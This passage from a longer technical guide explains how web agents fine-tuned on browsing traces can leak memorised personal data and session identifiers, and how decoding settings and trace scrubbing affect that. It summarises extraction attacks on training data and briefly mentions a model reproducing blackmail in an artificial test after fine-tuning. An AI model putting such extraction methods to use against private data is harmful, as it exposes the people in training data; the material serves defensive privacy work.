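Users of closed models can't easily repeat this attack, because the provider's software adds the template and controls its markers. That restriction doesn't prevent leaks in tool calls, since an agent's software puts the template in front of every request. More importantly, the attack leaves the user's turn empty for the model to fill in, whereas in live use the user's task is already there and the model goes on to write a tool call. The study didn't examine browsing traces, so it supports only the general point that a familiar format makes a model more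 likely to reproduce its fine-tuning data.

The tenfold undercount concerns near copies, so it matters for the details of Marta's trip but not for her session identifier.

### From no prompt to an exact prefix

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark measured how much training text a model reproduces as its prompt gets closer to the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training text, which an attack measures, from its propensity to do so when nobody is trying to extract anything. They compared five settings:

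- **No prompt:** only the marker for a new document.
- **Minimal cue:** the marker and one common word, such as "The".
- **Generic:** an everyday sentence written by a volunteer.
- **Specific:** a sentence from a source that the model has not seen but that resembles its training data.
- **Exact prefix:** the first 50 tokens of a training document.

They removed any generic or specific sentence that appeared in the training data. For each setting, they generated 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens at a temperature of 0.7 and searched the full training corpus for matches. The models were Comma (7 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (32 billion), and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus.

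| Setting | Comma | DFM Decoder, English corpus | DFM Decoder, Danish corpus | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| Minimal cue | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Generic | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Specific | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Exact prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Among the prompts with real sentences or passages, the more similar ones produced more long matches. Specific sentences produced two to seven times as many as generic ones, and exact prefixes produced several times as many as specific sentences.

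A model with nothing to respond to often writes whatever was most common in its training data, which helps explain the high rates without a prompt. Most of the longest matches were licences, code, page templates and other standard text. For OLMo 3, about 82% of the unprompted outputs looked like code. In the rest, the rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.3% for exact prefixes. Repetition doesn't explain everything, because Comma also produced matches whose opening 50 tokens occurred only once in the corpus. These appeared in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of outputs after an exact prefix.

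Given an exact prefix from a document, the model wrote the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, and most of the long matches came from other documents. If agents behave similarly, a request that resembles Marta's trace could cause the model to write a string from another person's trace.

The request about Casa do Rio would probably fall between the specific and exact-prefix settings, because it shares a long opening and some rare words with the trace but doesn't repeat the trace's text throughout. Barmina and colleagues mention real prompts in this range but leave them to future work. Their rates don't carry over directly to an agent, because they studied models without fine-tuning for conversation or tool use. They warn that such training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce memorised text.

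Chat models reproduce existing text in ordinary use too. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 harmless writing tasks to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also occurred in a 10-terabyte collection of web pages. Rates were similar in two sets of real conversations with older models.

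The models' explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as their creative writing, and the overlap exceeded 27% for encyclopedia-style articles. The most relevant comparison for agents is between news articles about real events from before the models' training cutoff and articles about later events. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Both groups were news articles, so the difference probably comes largely from the models having memorised coverage of the earlier events. A request about a hotel that appears in the traces could similarly make an agent more likely to repeat a recorded call.

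These percentages include common phrases as well as memorised text, since a common phrase can easily run to 50 characters. The web collection is also a substitute for training data that the companies have not disclosed, and it lacks anything private or published after March 2022. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. This method could find the recorded address of the hotel page, which has 71 characters, if it were in the collection, but it would miss "Marta Lindqvist", which is too short at 15.

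### When the model is uncertain

Similarity to the training data may not be the only trigger. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied cases in which a model stops following its instructions and starts writing something else, which is sometimes memorised text and sometimes nonsense. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy:

H = − Σ p · log p

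The sum runs over all possible next tokens. H is 0 if the model is certain of one token and largest if all tokens are equally likely. H rose sharply and stayed high for a series of tokens before the model began to write memorised text. The rise was usually smaller or shorter before the model wrote nonsense. Ko and colleagues regard this period of uncertainty as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of extraction they studied.

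This is compatible with the effect of similar prompts. A model can spread its probability across many continuations, happen to write the first few tokens of a memorised string, and then give the rest of the string a probability close to 1.

A failed search may have the same effect on an agent. When a search returns nothing useful, the model has no address to copy and many possible next steps, so its weights may have more influence on what it writes. The model may also have seen few failed searches in training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, removed from their training data every trace that contained an empty or failed tool result.

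There are also reasons to doubt this. After a failed search, the agent still has a clear task and a fixed format for its next call, so it may be uncertain only about which words to search for. The failure also makes its context less like a recorded run in which the search worked.

A long run could make the model less likely to repeat a recorded call, because the context fills with details of the current task and becomes less like any one trace. But the software may remove older tool results to save space, and the model might then have to recall an address that it could have copied earlier.

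All of this is a hypothesis, since no published study appears to have tested it on agents. A developer could test it by recording the entropy at the start of each argument and comparing how often memorised strings appear after failed searches with how often they appear after successful ones.

### File paths that models name without looking

The closest parallel to a leaked web address comes from coding agents. A coding agent opens a file by writing the file's path as an argument, and it normally searches the project first to find that path. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the right path without searching.

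One study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports (issues) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each of ten models received only the project's name and the text of an issue, and had to name a file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the real fix.

The models got 60% to 76% right, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, the paper gives 53% as the maximum, although its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Some issues mention the path or contain import statements that reveal it. Without those issues, o3 scored 70% on the benchmark and 47% on the other projects. The chart also shows lower scores, 43% to 59%, on a set of mostly newer issues from the benchmark's own projects.

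In another test, the models saw only the code just before the lines that the real fix changed. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of the tasks, depending on the model. Some of these passages may have been short enough to guess.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised both individual issues and the structure of the 12 projects. The comparison can't fully separate memory from skill, because the other projects may have file names that are harder to guess.

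Researchers disagreed about how much such memorisation mattered. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites three earlier papers that considered its effect limited, including the original SWE-bench paper, which found that an issue's difficulty did not depend on its date. *RepoMirage* (2026) objects that naming a path from an issue is not the same as solving the issue with an agent. Its analysis of actual runs found that GPT-5 had inspected only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. This could mean that GPT-5 already knew where to look or that it searched well.

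*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about the benchmark, with up to 15 attempts per task. Given a task's identifier and a short description, Claude Opus 4.5 named the exact file and method and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the identifier alone. These are selected examples from a deliberate attempt at extraction, so they show that the models had memorised some tasks but not how often this affects ordinary runs.

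In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed issues to the models piece by piece and found signs of recall in more than 65% of the tasks. They then ran coding agents on altered versions of the benchmark. Rewording the issue made no difference to the success rates of GPT 5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by 2 percentage points. Replacing the project's names for files, modules and functions with plausible alternatives lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points for all three. With all the alterations combined, the agents also took many more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project.

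If the drop reflects memory, the names in an agent's context are a stronger cue than the wording of the task. Paraphrasing a request to a web agent would then do little to prevent recall as long as the request still names the hotel.

However, the names may also have helped because they describe what the files contain. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, fine-tuned a model to rank files by their relevance to an issue, using each file's path and opening lines. They then took cases where the model had ranked the correct file first and swapped its displayed path with that of a random file. In 63% of these cases, the model then ranked the random file first, even though only the paths had changed. A model can therefore choose a path because it suits the issue, without remembering the fix.

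Chen, Yang and colleagues checked whether their changes made the tasks harder by applying them all at once to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The agent solved 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the changes, which supports memory as the explanation for the drop on the older tasks. But that is only 19 tasks each time, too few to rule out a moderate effect on difficulty.

The analogy with web agents is limited because the coding models probably learned the paths from public code, not from recorded tool calls, and because file paths follow conventions that web addresses need not. A programmer who knows the Django framework could guess that its username rules are in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. A model could similarly guess `casadorio.example/rooms`, but not the session identifier.

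## How sampling temperature changes the chance of a leak

If an agent's context closely resembles Marta's trace, the model may give `8f3a91c2` a high probability after `sid=`. Whether the agent then writes it depends on how the surrounding software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Developers can adjust this step without retraining the model, most often by changing the temperature.

### What temperature does

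At each step, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a probability pᵢ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1 again:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. A lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a higher one brings all the probabilities closer together. Some papers, including *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), give the formula in terms of logits. In that version, the software divides each logit by T before converting the logits to probabilities, which gives the same result.

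As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding always chooses that token, so the same context always leads to the same output. One continuation then has a probability of 1 and all others have a probability of 0 (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*).

### A worked example

Suppose a recorded web address ends in 20 memorised tokens. At each position, the model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. The chance of the whole ending is the product of the 20 probabilities:

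- At T = 1, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.
- At T = 0.5, each recorded token rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, and the whole ending to 0.78.
- At T = 2, each recorded token falls to 0.75, and the whole ending to 0.003.

With a branching token added just before the ending, the model might give an ordinary value a probability of 0.8 and the start of the memorised path 0.2. In the hotel example, the ordinary choice might be to end the address without a session identifier. Greedy decoding always takes the ordinary value, so it never reaches the memorised ending. At T = 0.5, the memorised path has a probability of 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.059 at the branch, and the chance of a leak is 0.059 × 0.78, or 4.6%.

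| Temperature | Ending alone | Ending after the branching token |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99.97% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Without the branch, the chance of a leak falls steadily as the temperature rises. With the branch, the chance rises from zero to a peak of about 5.5% near T = 0.6 and then falls, because a lower temperature makes the agent less likely to start on the memorised path but more likely to follow it to the end. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would almost double the leak rate here. The temperature would have to go below about 0.38 to bring the leak rate under its value at T = 1.

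Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so high temperatures reduce the chance of a leak much more sharply. If the remaining 0.1 at each position were spread evenly over 100 alternatives, the chance of the 20-token ending alone would still be 12% at T = 1. It would be 99.8% at T = 0.5 and about 2 in 10 trillion at T = 2.

The branch could also come before the address, when the model chooses in its reasoning which hotel page to open. A developer might sample the reasoning at a high temperature for variety and the tool call at a low one for reliability. Sampling the branch at T = 2 and the ending at T = 0.5 would give a 26% chance of a leak, far higher than at any single temperature in the table.

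### Cut-offs and fixed formats

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A memorised string becomes impossible if any of its tokens falls outside the set. If all of them stay in, the cut-off can make the string more likely by removing the alternatives. Small changes to top-p can have large effects in the example with the branching token, here at T = 1:

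| Top-p | At the branching token | At each later position | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Keeps only the ordinary value | Not reached | 0% |
| 0.85 | Keeps both options | Keeps only the recorded token | 20% |
| 0.95 | Keeps both options | Keeps both options | 2.4% |

Temperature and top-p also interact. Barmina and colleagues, whose prompt comparison appeared earlier, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, those settings give a 12% chance of a leak in the example. The temperature raises the probability of each recorded token in the ending from 0.9 to 0.958, which is just above the 0.95 threshold, so top-p removes the alternative.

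Agents may also use format-constrained decoding, which forces a tool call to follow a set structure. Before choosing each token, the software rules out tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This guarantees valid syntax, but an address field usually accepts any address, including a memorised one.

A strict format could cause a leak. Suppose the model has no session identifier to copy, and would leave the field empty with probability 0.9, start a memorised identifier with probability 0.06 and write something else with probability 0.04. If the format requires a value, the software removes the empty option, and the probability of starting a memorised identifier rises to 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. By contrast, a format that only accepted addresses from a fixed list would rule out any identifier not on it. There seem to be no published measurements of how format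 constraints affect memorised strings, so this is an inference from how the method works.

### From one call to millions

A small chance per call can become a near certainty over many calls. Hayes and colleagues built a measure of memorisation on this, which they call (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A string meets the definition if n independent attempts from the same prompt produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. If q is the chance on a single attempt, all n attempts miss with a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ. The condition is therefore:

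1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Researchers who know the string can calculate q without generating n outputs. They run the text through the model once, apply the decoding settings to the probabilities, and multiply the results for the recorded tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

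For the address with the branching token, the formula gives these results:

| Temperature | Chance per call (q) | Chance of at least one leak in 100 calls | Calls needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 99% | 64 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 91% | 122 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% | 2,833 |

With a hundred calls, the chance of seeing the leak at least once is almost the same at T = 0.5 as at T = 1, although the lower temperature would still produce about twice as many leaks.

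Most calls in a live service won't resemble Marta's trace. Suppose an agent service makes 5 million calls a day, and one in 100,000, or 50 a day, has a context close enough to hers to give the probabilities in the example. The service should expect about 2.3 leaks a day at T = 0.5, 1.2 a day at T = 1, and one every 19 days at T = 2. In reality, each context would have its own q, and the expected number of leaks would be the sum of those values over all calls. If the model had memorised thousands of strings, the total would be the sum over all calls and all strings.

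Ordinary users of a live service unknowingly make the same attempts that an attacker has to make deliberately. Hayes and colleagues note that outsiders can often verify extracted data such as a card number. Similarly, a website that receives an old session identifier can immediately check whether it issued that identifier.

### Experiments with decoding settings

One of the first extraction attacks on large language models, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), generated large sets of samples using three sampling strategies and recovered data including a person's name, email address and phone number. Later studies mostly used greedy decoding. One argument for this was that random sampling favours novel text and so would find less memorised text.

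Hayes and colleagues found cases like the branching example, in which greedy decoding missed memorised text because of a single token. In one, they gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The next 36 recorded tokens were all the model's first choice, and the 37th was its second. Greedy decoding took the first choice and diverged from the original, although every remaining token would have been the model's first choice if the 37th had been correct. Top-k sampling, with k = 40 and T = 1, reproduced the whole 50-token ending in 16.2% of attempts. In another case, greedy decoding gave the wrong Olympic year for a Japanese handball player, while sampling reproduced the original text 9% of the time.

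To see how common this was, the researchers used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of Pythia's training data. They split each email into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token ending. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the endings. Top-k sampling needed about 17 attempts per email to have a 50% chance of matching that rate, and about 169 for a 99.9% chance. With no limit on attempts, it could reproduce 9.04% of the endings. For Pythia 12B, greedy decoding reproduced 3.07%, and unlimited sampling could reproduce 16.07%.

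The unlimited figures probably include some text that the models could have written without memorising it. A comparison with 10,000 emails outside the training data suggests that such text was a small part of the total at realistic numbers of attempts. After 500,000 attempts each, only 0.3% of those emails had reached a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

The team also varied k, top-p and temperature on the Enron emails. With many attempts, looser settings, including higher temperatures, generally reproduced more of the endings. With few attempts, tighter settings often reproduced more. For example, the share of endings with at least a 10% chance of being reproduced on a single attempt was about 1.5% with k = 2, slightly above the greedy rate, but below that rate with k = 40 and k = 80. The settings had no strict ranking, because loosening one can make a recorded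 token easier to sample or give more probability to its alternatives.

The finding that higher temperatures reach more strings is compatible with the worked example, in which high temperatures make leaks rare, because the two measure different things. Hayes and colleagues counted the different strings that would appear at least once, while the table shows how often one string would appear per call. A higher temperature could therefore expose a wider range of people's data over a year and still cause fewer leaks in total.

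The decoding method can also change which model looks safer. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more endings than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate at every number of attempts. A developer who compares two fine-tuned agents using greedy decoding but then runs the chosen one with sampling might pick the agent that leaks more.

Tiwari and Suh (2024) reached similar conclusions with different models in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They compared six decoding schemes on Llama and OPT, two model families from Meta. Random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts per string, and within about 20 in all but one case. For an attacker with 30 attempts, judging the risk from a single attempt understated it by a factor of up to 2.14.

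They also found that later tokens in a string were up to ten times easier to extract than earlier ones. This supports the idea that the start of a memorised path is often the main obstacle to extracting it.

All these comparisons used models released between 2021 and 2023 and text from pre-training. Barmina and colleagues tested the much newer OLMo 3 32B, but with only one combination of temperature and top-p. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of temperatures for a web agent fine-tuned on traces, or for the strongest commercial models of 2026. The arithmetic applies to any model that samples one token at a time, but the token probabilities could be quite different for these models.

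### Measuring memorised books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed use of this method on somewhat newer models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The models included Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024.

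The procedure slides a window through each book:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens, and use the first 50 as the prompt.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would write exactly the next 50, using top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1.
3. Count the passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.
4. Move forward by 10 characters and repeat. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.

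A 50-token ending reaches the 0.1% threshold if its tokens have an average probability of about 87%. To check that the threshold was strict enough, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 1% chance of extraction covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. In a random sample of Books3 passages, only about 0.6% had at least a 0.1% chance of extraction from the same model. A model with a low average can therefore still have memorised a few texts almost completely. Similarly, an agent could have memorised one frequent traveller's searches and hardly anything else.

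The study kept the temperature at 1, but its probabilities suggest how a lower temperature would affect leaks. A 50-token passage with a 50% chance of being generated has an average probability of 98.6% per token. If each token had that probability and only one alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the chance of generating the whole passage to about 99%.

The researchers also tested beam search, a deterministic method that tracks several candidate continuations and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. The researchers helped it only by supplying the next chapter heading whenever it tried to stop at the end of a chapter. Removing randomness therefore doesn't prevent a model from reproducing memorised text.

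Beam search can also recover text that sampling rarely produces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up by Cooper and colleagues, reports that beam search often recovered, in one attempt, near-exact copies of passages that had only about a 0.1% chance under sampling. An agent that samples one token at a time would not produce these passages as easily.

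The book experiments are weak evidence of how often an agent would leak in practice. The researchers supplied 50 exact tokens from each book, and popular books are widely quoted online. The models also had not been fine-tuned for conversation or tool use.

Applying the method to tool calls would also require care with short strings. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of 10-token endings from Wikipedia passages in its training data, and comparable endings it had never seen about a quarter as often. The end of an address such as `?city=lisbon&lang=en` is similarly easy to predict. Lower temperatures make predictable strings more common whether or not the model has memorised them.

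### Lowering or raising the temperature

Lowering the temperature enough makes a leak less likely if the memorised path starts with an unlikely token. It doesn't help if the recorded token is already the most likely one at every position, as happened with some of the repeated codes in the OpenAI canary tests.

Greedy decoding can even produce a string that random sampling would practically never produce. For 50-token endings from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the text. They suggest calling a string extractable only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts, which excludes such endings under ordinary sampling. But a 50-token ending also has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ if each token has a probability of 0.29. If each token were also the most likely one at its position, greedy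 decoding would produce the whole ending every time.

The zero in the greedy row of the worked example also applies to only one context. Suppose a slightly different wording makes the memorised path more likely at the branch in one of every 20 similar requests. Greedy decoding would then leak in 5% of these requests, about twice the rate in the example at T = 1. A fixed prompt that never leaks during testing therefore doesn't show that greedy decoding is safe for other users' requests.

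Raising the temperature makes exact copies of long strings rarer, but it can make short ones more common. Suppose Marta's name takes five tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and each of the other four the same 0.9 as before. The chance of the full name is 0.01% at T = 0.5, 0.7% at T = 1 and 2.9% at T = 2. The higher temperature makes the first token much more likely, and the four that follow are too few for their lower probabilities to cancel this out.

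More randomness can also lead to copies with small errors. Tiwari and Suh examined four-token names of people, places and organisations. With ordinary sampling, at least 36% of the names from one dataset and 52% from another were more likely to appear with one wrong token than exactly right. With top-k sampling, this was true of only about 10%, because one wrong token usually led to others. Such near copies could still reveal the details of Marta's trip.

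A high temperature also makes the agent's intended calls less accurate. Suppose the agent has to copy a 20-token address from its search results to request a page, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 and a single wrong token the remaining 0.001. The agent copies the whole address correctly 98% of the time at T = 1, but only 54% of the time at T = 2.

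## Preparing traces and training so that less is memorised

Sampling settings affect how often a memorised string appears in a tool call, but they don't remove it from the model's weights. Developers can do more before training, when Marta's name and session identifier are still only text in a file. No published study seems to have measured how well any preparation method works on browsing traces, so the available figures come from emails, medical records and other text.

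### Recording less

A developer first has to decide which fields to record. A text-based search agent learns from the task, the reasoning, the calls and the results that the recorded agent read. It doesn't need cookies, request headers or the browser's background traffic. Some recorders save more than the agent needs. For example, *rtrvr data* lists API and network calls among the contents of each run. Engineers who want such records to find out why a run failed can keep them outside the training set, in a separate file with restricted access and a deletion date.

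The recorder should save the address the agent requested, which may differ from the one the browser shows after the page opens. If the hotel's site adds `sid=8f3a91c2` on opening, saving the requested address is enough to keep that identifier out of the recorded argument. When a person does the browsing, the recorder should save the address of the link they clicked. Using a fresh browser profile and a test account also keeps the person's own bookings off the page, but it doesn't suit tasks that depend on a real account's history.

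### Cleaning web addresses

A cleaning script should split each address into its domain, path and parameters, then decode them, because a plain text search for "Marta Lindqvist" would miss `Marta%20Lindqvist`. It can then treat each parameter separately. In the example, it should keep `city=lisbon`, which determines what the page shows, but can remove `utm_source` and `sid`. It should also check the path, since a password-reset link may contain its code there.

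The script can remove known tracking and session parameters, or it can keep only approved parameters. The first approach misses session identifiers with unfamiliar names. The second protects private data better but deletes more parameters that pages need.

Deleting a parameter can leave an address that no longer leads to the recorded page. If the hotel's site keeps the travel dates in the session, the shortened address might open an empty search form, while the trace still shows a list of rooms. No tool runs during SFT, so training would continue without an error, and the model would learn to expect rooms from an address that doesn't return any. A developer can check by opening the cleaned address in a fresh browser and comparing the page with the recorded text, unless opening it would trigger an action such as confirming a booking. If the page does need the parameter, the script can replace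 its value with a random one of the same length and character set. The address won't work, but the model will still practise copying long strings exactly.

The script has to make the same change in the search result and in the page fetch. If it removes the identifier only from the search result, the model has to recall the value instead of copying it. If it removes the identifier only from the page fetch, the model learns to shorten the addresses it sees, and some of the shortened addresses will fail.

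### Replacing personal values

Names and dates also need consistent substitutes. For each trace, the script can keep a table that links every personal value to one substitute, and apply that table to the task, reasoning, calls and results. The table must cover every form of a value, such as "Marta", "M. Lindqvist" and the name inside an email address.

Replacing a value should also preserve the relationship between its different forms. In their email-rewriting test, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the models memorised a code more strongly the harder it was to work out from the email. If "14 May" becomes "4 June" in the task, `05-14` should therefore become `06-04` in the web address, so that the model can still work out one from the other.

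The simplest substitute is a blank placeholder such as `[NAME]`. It can't identify anyone, but the model may learn to write it in live calls and search for "[NAME] quiet hotel Lisbon". The risk is greatest if the placeholder appears only in the call. If it also appears in the task, the model can learn to copy whatever the task has in that position, which will be a real name in live use.

A realistic substitute keeps the trace closer to the tasks the agent will face. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tested this kind of substitution on 10,000 Enron emails, in which one address appeared 879 times. They kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every later one with a random address of the same form. For comparison, they also removed headers that contained repeated addresses. They then prompted the trained models with 16,000 passages of ordinary web text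 and counted how many of the original addresses the models wrote. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training data | Share of addresses reproduced | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 0.308% | – |
| Random substitutes | 0.049% | +5.7% |
| Repeated headers removed | 0.084% | +23.9% |

The prompts didn't target the addresses, so the test is closer to ordinary use than most extraction attacks are. However, the method leaves one real copy of every address and replaces each later occurrence with a different substitute. If it were applied to names in a browsing trace, the task might name one person and the search query another, and the model would learn to write names that are absent from its context.

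Realistic substitutes can also point to real people or sites. Joshi and Smith built theirs from common names and domains, so some could be working addresses. Domains reserved for examples, such as those ending in `.example`, avoid this for web and email addresses, but an invented name may still belong to someone. Using a new substitute in each trace is also better, because a model trained on many traces with the same invented traveller may start entering her details when it books hotels for real users.

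Some values are hard to replace. If a task asks what a well-known scientist discovered, changing the scientist's name makes the recorded results wrong. A developer can keep such names when the task only concerns public facts, but must then decide who counts as a public figure.

The script can only replace what it detects. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out that pattern matching can't reliably find personal names. To label personal data in 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, they combined pattern matching with a language model and manual checks. Traces would probably need a similar combination, because software also missed full names in the Spanish search data.

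### Removing secrets

Passwords, access keys and active session identifiers need stricter treatment than names, because a stranger can use them directly. The script should delete them everywhere, and the account's owner should cancel them so that a missed copy is useless. If an agent has to log in, the trace can contain a label such as `hotel_login`, which the agent's software replaces with the real password only when it runs the call. The password then never reaches the model, but the live tools have to support such labels. If a secret is spread through a trace in ways the script can't follow, the developer should discard the trace.

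### The example trace before and after

| Part | Recorded | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a quiet hotel near Santa Apolónia station in Lisbon for Marta Lindqvist, 14–16 May. It must have a lift. | Find a quiet hotel near Santa Apolónia station in Lisbon for Elin Sandmark, 4–6 June. It must have a lift. |
| Search query | `Marta Lindqvist quiet hotel Santa Apolónia Lisbon 14-16 May lift` | `quiet hotel Santa Apolónia Lisbon 4-6 June lift` |
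| Address in the search result | `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon&utm_source=spring_mail&sid=8f3a91c2` | `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon` |
| Address in the page fetch | The same address | The same shortened address |
| Page text and answer | – | Unchanged |

The dates move by three weeks, which preserves the length of the stay and, within the same year, the days of the week. The task still contains a name because live users will name people, but the prepared query leaves it out so that the model practises searching without it. Someone has to check that the recorded results still fit the new query and dates. Marta's colleagues might still recognise the trip from the station and the lift, but removing those details would make the task meaningless.

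### Merging near-duplicates

Exact deduplication removes only identical text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on the same web data with and without deduplication. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because many near copies survived.

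Near copies add to memorisation in fine-tuning as well as in pre-training. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that a fine-tuned model memorised a 100-token passage almost as well from copies with four tokens changed as from exact copies. The usual filters for exact repeats miss these near copies if the four changes are spread evenly.

Near-duplicate traces appear whenever an agent retries a task or a user rewords one. If each trace has its own substitute values, two recordings of the same trip will look less alike. The developer should therefore compare temporary versions of the traces in which every name, date and identifier is replaced by its type, then group the traces that match closely and keep one or a few from each group.

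Merging traces can remove useful examples, because a second attempt may show the agent recovering from an error. Limiting the number of traces per person, account and website keeps more variety than merging every group into one trace. Counting how many traces contain each unusual argument also helps, and would reveal the key of a shared account. But a low count doesn't prove that a string is safe. In the hospital data, the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it.

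### Removing a string or changing a behaviour

If no form of `8f3a91c2` remains in the training data, the model can't memorise it from that data. The model may still have memorised the string during pre-training or an earlier round of fine-tuning, and cleaning the new data doesn't undo that.

A behaviour, such as putting the traveller's name into every search, is harder to remove because a model can learn it from many different traces, including some that contain no name. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research post from 2026, describes fine-tuning the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. When another Gemini model had written the training answers, the fine-tuned model's output often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. This happened much less when the answers came from other companies' models.

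At least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date for 734 of the prompts. When the researchers dropped these examples, the doubts about the year hardly changed. When they kept these prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with ones from the other set, the doubts disappeared. They found the same pattern for blackmail in an artificial test scenario, using the 540 prompts whose answers contained role-play. They don't know exactly why the behaviour survives filtering. The remaining answers may contain milder versions of it, or they may fit a general character that the model has learned to imitate.

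For agents, this suggests that deleting every trace with a name in the search query may not stop the model from putting names into queries. Rewriting those queries, as in the prepared trace, gives the model an example of what to do instead. This is an inference, because the post covered two behaviours in one model family and didn't examine tool calls. The inference also doesn't apply to stored strings, where deletion and replacement should work equally well if they catch every copy.

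### Fewer passes over the data

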